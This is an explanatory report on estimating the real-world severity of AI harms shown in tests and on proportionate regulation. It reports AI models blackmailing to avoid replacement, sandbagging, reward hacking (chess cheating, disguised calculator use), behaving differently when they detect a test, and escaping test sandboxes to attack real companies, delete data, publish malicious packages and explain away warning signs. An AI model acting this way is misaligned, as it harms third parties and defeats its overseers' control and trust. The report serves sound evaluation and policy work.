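# From AI Harms Shown in Tests to Real-World Severity and Proportionate Regulation

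## What is a lab-demonstrated harm, and why does its severity not follow from the test?

A lab-demonstrated harm, or demonstrated harm, is a harmful capability or behaviour that an AI model has shown in a test, whether or not it hurt anyone. For example, a model might give a novice working instructions for a dangerous procedure, break into a computer network that researchers built for the test, or lie to the person operating it. Developers, government institutes and academics run these tests, often before a model's release. Companies and governments rely on the results when deciding whether a release should go ahead.

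Severity means how bad a harm is if it happens, in a stated unit such as deaths or dollars. Testers usually measure the share of tasks a model completed, or the number of runs in which it lied. Converting those results into deaths or dollars takes facts that the testers did not collect: who will use the model, against whom, how well the victims defend themselves and how much they stand to lose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the resulting mismatch the "evaluation gap" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

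### The kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries or when testers push it. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do in a given situation, such as whether it hides a mistake when admitting it would mean failing the task. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only the tools they already had, such as web search. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups.

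Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are sets of computers that a model can attack without harming anyone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. No model from before that year had completed it. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers play the attacker and look for ways past a model's safeguards.

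CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts tests by whether they examine a model's outputs or the effect of those outputs on people and systems. A test of outputs can show that a model is able to recite a laboratory protocol, but if the protocol is also on the internet, the model may be of little use to a criminal. Even the tests that involve people measure stand-ins for the real danger. Researchers can't carry out a biological attack to find out whether a model would help with one, so they measure the accuracy of its answers or the hours it saves in planning.

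### Risk as a product of three numbers

Risk analysts in older industries break a danger into parts and estimate each part. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do the same for AI, and the core of their method is one multiplication, which Anterola and colleagues write as:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of times a year that someone attempts the harmful act. For a behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying to a user, N is the number of occasions on which it could occur. P is the probability that the whole chain of events from the attempt to the damage completes, and h is the average harm when it does. The product is the expected harm, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

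P is itself a product of several probabilities. Suppose an attack needs five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did. The whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time, and a model that makes one step certain raises that only to 41%. But if that step had been the bottleneck, with a 10% chance of success, the same help would multiply the attacker's overall chance of success by ten. So a perfect score on one step can mean very little or a great deal, depending on steps that the test may have left out.

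The other two numbers can vary even more. Suppose models A and B both complete the same simulated attack in 60% of attempts. A's developer offers it only to vetted customers and closes accounts that look suspicious, while B's developer lets anyone download it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 60% | 60% |
| Malicious attempts per year (N) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an attempt ends in damage (P) | 2% | 10% |
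| Average damage per success (h) | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20,000 | $20,000,000 |

The gap is a thousandfold, even though no row contains an outlandish number. Both values of P are far below 60% because a real attacker has to find a victim, get past people who are watching, and turn the access into money.

A and B could even be the same model under two release plans. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of release with a multiplier on expected harm, set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. The multiplier is below 1 when the developer restricts access, and can be above 1 when anyone can download the model, since users can then copy it and remove its safeguards. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign, lists similar sources of risk beyond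 the model's abilities, including the number of users, attackers' capacity and motivation, and the vulnerability of their targets.

Most company safety policies do not use these numbers. Instead, they name a level of capability and attach safeguards to it. Murray and colleagues object that a developer who never estimates the risk cannot know how far the safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. That seems right, though the estimates have serious problems too. A full risk model estimates each step from capability to damage, and it needs many inputs that nobody has measured well.

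### Does the test measure the right thing, and does the result travel?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear failure of construct validity in tests of whether a model is aware of its own situation. Researchers often test for this awareness by asking the model questions about itself, but the score doesn't show whether the model answered correctly because it has that awareness or because its training text contained the answers.

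Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half relied on a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or on no definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes from the same review that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Safety benchmarks have a further weakness, which *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Researchers turn an abstract idea such as harmfulness into a set of prompts, then turn the model's responses into a number. About 68% of the benchmarks in that survey use single, isolated exchanges with a model, although someone planning a crime over several weeks would probably have many connected ones.

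External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions in which researchers measured it. A model that gets through a practice network may fail on a real one. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) says that a realistic cyber test has to account for noisy inputs, incomplete information and the human factor. For studies with human participants, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about short, artificial tasks and participants chosen because they were easy to recruit. It adds that a finding about one version of a model may not transfer to another, which matters because versions change so fast.

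Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and copying itself to other machines. Three of them rated each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. None of the 19 achieved high external validity. The studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so this finding is about the quality of the studies and doesn't show what current models would do. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has significant flaws, and they explicitly do not mean that the danger is improbable. They argue that artificial tests may understate the real risk.

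They also point out that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity when testing for the most dangerous properties. The fully realistic way to learn whether a model could spread across the internet and resist removal is to let it try, so a regulator who waits for evidence of that quality is in effect waiting for the harm to happen.

### Marginal risk

Even if a test is valid in both senses and a model really can explain how to do something dangerous, it still matters whether people could have done it without the model. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already allows. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out the idea for models that anyone can download. For example, these models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is publicly available online.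 The model's answers look gravely dangerous on their own, but they may add hardly any danger to what a web search already allows. The paper therefore says analysts should describe the existing risk and defences before they claim that a model makes things worse, and should consider how easily defences could adapt.

Marginal risk is N × P × h with the model minus N × P × h without it. A model can raise any of the three. For example, it might draw in people who would not otherwise have attacked, without making existing attackers more skilled.

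The subtraction has to be in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper also raises the harder problem of what to subtract. "Without the model" could mean a world with no AI, or a world with every AI system now on the market, including those of competitors. If a company may also count the systems it expects competitors to release, it can excuse its own recklessness by predicting that they will be reckless too.

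Even with a fairly chosen baseline, marginal risk can mislead if the baseline rises with each new model. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. If each of twenty successive models adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little, even though total risk has grown to more than two and a half times its original level. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first, then measuring the increments against it.

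### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested by people who did a poor job of drawing it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish lower bounds on capability but cannot establish upper bounds.

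Their best example is from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. A later project gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work and lets it use tools. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating the first result as a ceiling would have understated the model's success rate by a factor of twenty.

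Computing power has a similar effect. On the 32-step network, performance improved by up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), and Anterola and colleagues report no sign of a plateau. Small samples add uncertainty. Two completed attacks in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, and even zero in ten does not rule out a rate of 25%. Models also sometimes underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues say experiments have already produced this behavior.

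How much this matters depends on the threat. For misuse by criminals, testers need only be better than the criminals at getting results out of the model, which is feasible against amateurs but doubtful against a state. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this standard fails for a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

Successes also need checking. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found that tests which record only the final outcome are vulnerable to behaviour that makes the score a poor measure of ability. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may also succeed by ignoring a security policy that it would have to follow in real use. Reading the log of its actions can reveal this. Even a genuine success shows only a minimum level of ability. The expected harm can still be close to zero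 if hardly anyone attempts the act or if it does little damage.

### Two errors in policy

A government that responds to a test result can regulate against a danger that would never have come. The rule then burdens people with expense, lost time, intrusion, and delayed or lost products, and they get nothing in return. The government can also fail to act on a real danger, and people are harmed. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be useless and hard to remove, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

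Proportionality means that a rule should be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive for what it achieves (courts have a more exact test). The first error can make the response too heavy for the danger, and the second can make it too light.

Test results can err in either direction, so a regulator cannot apply a standard correction, such as treating every alarming score as a tenth as bad as it looks. Tidy test environments and information that was already public make a model look more dangerous than it is. Weak scaffolding, small budgets and sandbagging make it look safer. Several of these can affect a single test at once, and a regulator cannot tell from the score which one dominates.

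## Do models misbehave in ordinary use as often as they do in tests?

Models usually misbehave much less often in ordinary use than in tests, because researchers build most behaviour tests around situations that bring out bad behaviour. The gap is hard to estimate and varies enormously between behaviours. In a few cases, real use has exposed a problem that the tests missed.

### The blackmail experiment

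In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the study *Agentic Misalignment*. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes it as a series of stress tests in simulated companies, where models controlled an email account. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier version of the scenario. The model reads emails implying that the company will soon replace it with a new system and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. It can accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

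When Anthropic tested 16 models, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. In a separate version of the test, the researchers prompted Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested.

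The 96% rate applies only to a model that faces replacement, knows a damaging secret about the person responsible, can send email and has few other options. The rate in ordinary use would be 96% multiplied by the share of real tasks that look like this, which the experiment didn't measure. If that share were one in ten million, blackmail would also occur in about one task in ten million. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such case in real use.

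The best-known criticism of this kind of study is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced wonderful anecdotes, but the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

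Summerfield and colleagues think that scenario writers may be doing something similar. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary materials that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Without a less contrived version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the scenario. Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. Nobody would worry if a model wavered after being told to recommend dessert A and then told that dessert B is better, yet some studies that report models "resisting shutdown" also give the model two conflicting instructions.

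A broad definition of misbehavior can also inflate its measured rate. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

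Researchers who build such scenarios can reasonably reply that they have to provoke rare behaviour to study it. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every ten million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, but a service handling a billion conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases daily. In an earlier experiment, a model traded shares on inside information and then lied about it. Summerfield and colleagues note that the researchers called this result an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice.

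Both sides can be right. A provoked test can show that a behaviour is possible, and a set of them with proper controls can show what triggers it. But journalists and politicians are much more likely than the people who ran the experiment to mistake the 96% figure for a forecast of ordinary use.

### Correcting for what people really ask

Safety benchmarks raise the same problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the thresholds between levels. Most benchmarks could therefore count a crude joke and a usable attack plan as one failure each.

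The review proposes a simple correction for frequency. It multiplies the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests of some kind by the share of real queries that are of that kind:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The worked example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between volunteers and older versions of ChatGPT.

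| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, because a table in the main text swaps the refusal rates for sexual content and violence. The model dates from March 2024 and the conversations are older, so the figures can't be used to assess current systems, but they do show why the method is useful. Haiku handles sexual content and violence about equally well if judged by refusal rates, but after the correction the two differ by a factor of almost ten, and sexual content and self-harm differ by a factor of a thousand.

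The correction assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts, which nobody has shown. It also leaves out severity. A thousand explicit stories may do less harm than one answer that encourages a suicide, so a regulator who ranked dangers by the last column of the table could rank the lesser danger higher.

Potential harm also depends on how many people use a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The paper estimates that the potential harm from OpenAI's model is about 14 times as large, mainly because it assigns ChatGPT a 59% share of use and Claude 3%. This estimate is a rough illustration that relies on assumed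 usage and doesn't count injured people.

### Reading real conversations

A more direct approach is to look at what a model did with real users. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, alongside six general-purpose models on four published test sets. They then audited 20,000 real Ash conversations from September and December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

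On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for the other models. When the testers added "This is for a presentation" to the self-harm prompts, Ash's failure rate rose from 0.4% to 10%. On two of the other test sets, every model scored close to 100%, so those sets could no longer distinguish good models from mediocre ones.

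For the audit, a language model flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier, a program that checks for signs of risk, had already flagged 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had pointed the user to crisis resources in all but three of those 80 conversations, and those three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

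Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash failed in 0.38% of flagged conversations, or three out of 800, but many of the 800 were false alarms. Three out of 20,000 is 0.015%, which mostly reflects how few conversations involve any risk. Three out of 80 is 3.75%, which is the figure that matters to someone at risk whom the classifier has missed. All three percentages are correct, and a company could report whichever suited it.

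The researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, in case the flagging model had missed something. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. This is reassuring about the failure rate across all conversations, which the researchers calculate has an upper limit of 0.5%. But it is weak evidence about how Ash responds to people at risk, because six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

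Dividing the test result by the audit result would not give a conversion factor, because the test set counts harmful content and the audit counts missing crisis resources. The study also included no real conversations from the six other models, so it can't show whether a model that fails half the test prompts does badly with real users.

Reading real conversations turned up things that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user made up a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting on it. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages.

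### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An audit of real use comes after release, when any harm may already have happened. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to get similar information beforehand. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in service, strip out identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
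2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Use a fixed grader (another model with written instructions) to count each known kind of misbehaviour, and record the rate as a forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare.

For example, if 12 of 100,000 replayed conversations contain a lie about using a tool, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. The sample consists of real user requests, so nobody has to guess what users will ask.

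The researchers tested the replay method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would. The replay's forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

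For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that the replay was no better on average than the much simpler method of assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was more accurate in 8. So the replay is useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which a developer can't know in advance.

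One of the forecasts was far too low. GPT-5.1 had developed a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the software that ran the replay and the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, and they say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause. That may be right, but a developer who had relied on this forecast would have badly underestimated how often the model did this.

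The design leaves other gaps. The replay covers only one reply, and old conversations can't contain the new uses that a more capable model will attract. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and programmers who use the models through their own software. Failures as rare as one in ten million will almost never appear, so the researchers still want targeted stress tests alongside the replay.

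Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools, with access to the original records and a copy of the code from that time. On coding work by OpenAI's staff, a judging model shown one real and one simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

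Regulators and academics can't see a company's private conversations, so they would need a public substitute. WildChat, a set of public conversations, works fairly well for ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data, even though the public conversations were two to three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a wide spread, with 95% of WildChat predictions falling within about 11-fold of the real rate. In the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or about having finished a job, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A regulator who relied on public data would therefore have the least accurate estimates for agents.

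Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often each misbehaved on WildChat prompts, then compared the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial scenarios. For the 11 models on both lists, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Perhaps artificial tests can show which of two models behaves worse even when their rates mean little. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest the rankings may also agree because Petri's overall score largely reflects everyday faults, such as made-up facts, and only slightly reflects the dramatic failures it was designed to find.

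### What happens when a model can tell it is in a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a second copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, depending on the test. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

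Summerfield and colleagues had objected to earlier experiments of this sort because sorting transcripts on request is different from being aware of a test while taking it. The objection is fair, and a second measurement is more telling because it uses the reasoning a model writes out while working. The OpenAI team searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. They found them in 26.8% of runs on a set of scheming tests and in 0.018% of real conversations, a ratio of about 1,500 to 1. These rates may undercount how often the model was aware of a test, since models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

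A model that detects a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test, compared with 55.1% when it stated that the situation was real. If models generally behaved better when they detected a test, tests would understate misbehaviour and a regulator could treat their results as a minimum. But a model may also act more recklessly in a test because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, and several accidents in 2026 suggest that this happens.

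### When tests reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. It had given Claude models hacking exercises with fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents found in the first search, and Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, adds a fourth.

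Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was up for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it identified the target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January, after several failed attempts to abort its task.

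UK AISI also had an accident in late July, in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. Across 122 runs of a hacking challenge, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models created fake online identities and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI wrote in its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. Meta and Google have also confirmed that models of theirs entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

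The known damage is small compared with what people usually fear from AI hacking, but the record of it is incomplete. Neither of the first two companies Anthropic contacted had noticed the intrusion, so victims can't be relied on to report such incidents.

The incidents give widely different rates of misbehaviour. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in AISI's tests. When Anthropic later rebuilt the situation as a simulation, with another model trying to draw out bad behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers many models and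 exercises and the first search missed some transcripts. Even so, the frequency of roughly the same behaviour changed by a factor of thousands with the model, the task and the set-up.

The incidents also bear on whether a model's behaviour is harmless if it believes it is in a test. In July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been misinformed and seemed to think that everything was simulated. It had changed its mind by September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with increasingly clear signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. If so, the model's belief that it was in a test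 does little to excuse its behaviour, and a model with the same habit could explain away warning signs outside a test.

None of these incidents happened in ordinary use. The testers had told the models to hack something, had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, and in Anthropic's cases had given them false information. AISI said that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, according to The Record. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. It also thinks the behaviour is unlikely where nobody has asked for a cyberattack, but its own follow-up casts some doubt on this. In simulated programming jobs unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its workspace in 59% of runs. However, those jobs could not be finished without probing or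 crossing a boundary, and nobody knows how often users set jobs like that.

Anthropic had not foreseen any of this from its pre-release tests, which had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. It has now added one. Its newer models do better on the simulated version, where Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. More simulations may not settle this, because whenever the newer models did serious harm in Anthropic's version, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was fake.

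## Do high scores on biology tests mean that novices can do more in a real laboratory?

High scores may mean that novices can do a little more in a real laboratory, but much less than you would expect from the scores. In 2025, AI models helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer. They helped modestly at best with physical laboratory work, and the main trial was too small to measure this well. Both findings are about models that are now more than a year old.

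### What companies test

Much of the evidence that companies publish on biological risk comes from benchmarks. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' tests. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published anything about testing for biological risk.

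By then models had overtaken human experts on most public benchmarks. The hardest of the common ones, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of these virologists, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

Ho and Berg treat a low score as good evidence that a model adds little danger, but they find a high score ambiguous. A written question can't test whether someone has steady hands or access to a laboratory. They find the companies' private tests hard to interpret too. In one planning trial, Anthropic's threshold for concern appeared to be five times the score of people using only the internet, who scored 25%. That would put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether a score could exceed 100%.

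Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything new about what models can do. But recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk, so the scores still give some reason for concern.

### Two studies of novices

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps people rather than how well it answers questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

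The participants received goals but no instructions. They worked on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used can't replicate on its own. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that needed only a computer. Some problems were short questions, while others involved programming or long planning tasks.

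| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Setting | Physical laboratory | Computer |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Measure of success | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy on the problems |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Effect of AI | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

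The last row contains two different kinds of ratio. A risk ratio divides one success rate by the other, while an odds ratio divides one set of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the other. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The study's own summary therefore overstates the result when it describes the novices as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase.

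Even three and a half times is a large improvement. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the time limit may explain some of their disadvantage.

### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

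Only nine people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks, which is too few to prove that AI doesn't help. One or two people could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have appeared to help.

The main result leaves the effect of AI very uncertain. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

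Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, here a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had almost doubled the novices' completion rate, the trial would have failed to detect it nearly two times out of three.

The trial was weak because the work proved harder than expected. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet and 27% with AI. The results count against that gain of 15 percentage points, since a rough calculation from the completion numbers puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 points. But the forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and that ratio is still inside the trial's interval.

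Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% probability that AI helps. The 1.42 figure is probably the best single estimate from the trial, though the team chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

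The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. Still, the pattern would be surprising if AI didn't help.

A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States also gives mild support to the view that AI helps. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees a common laboratory task. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, and the researchers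 say the pilot was too small for a statistically significant result.

### Why better answers did not become better laboratory work

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than the laboratory trial did. Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used many of the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The difference is partly because physical work takes skills that are hard to learn from text. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

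Novices also had trouble getting good answers out of the models. Even in tests on a computer, they often did worse than the models did alone. On one set of questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. A novice may not know what to ask, or may reject a correct answer in favour of a wrong one. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But using the models more didn't obviously help, since the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest.

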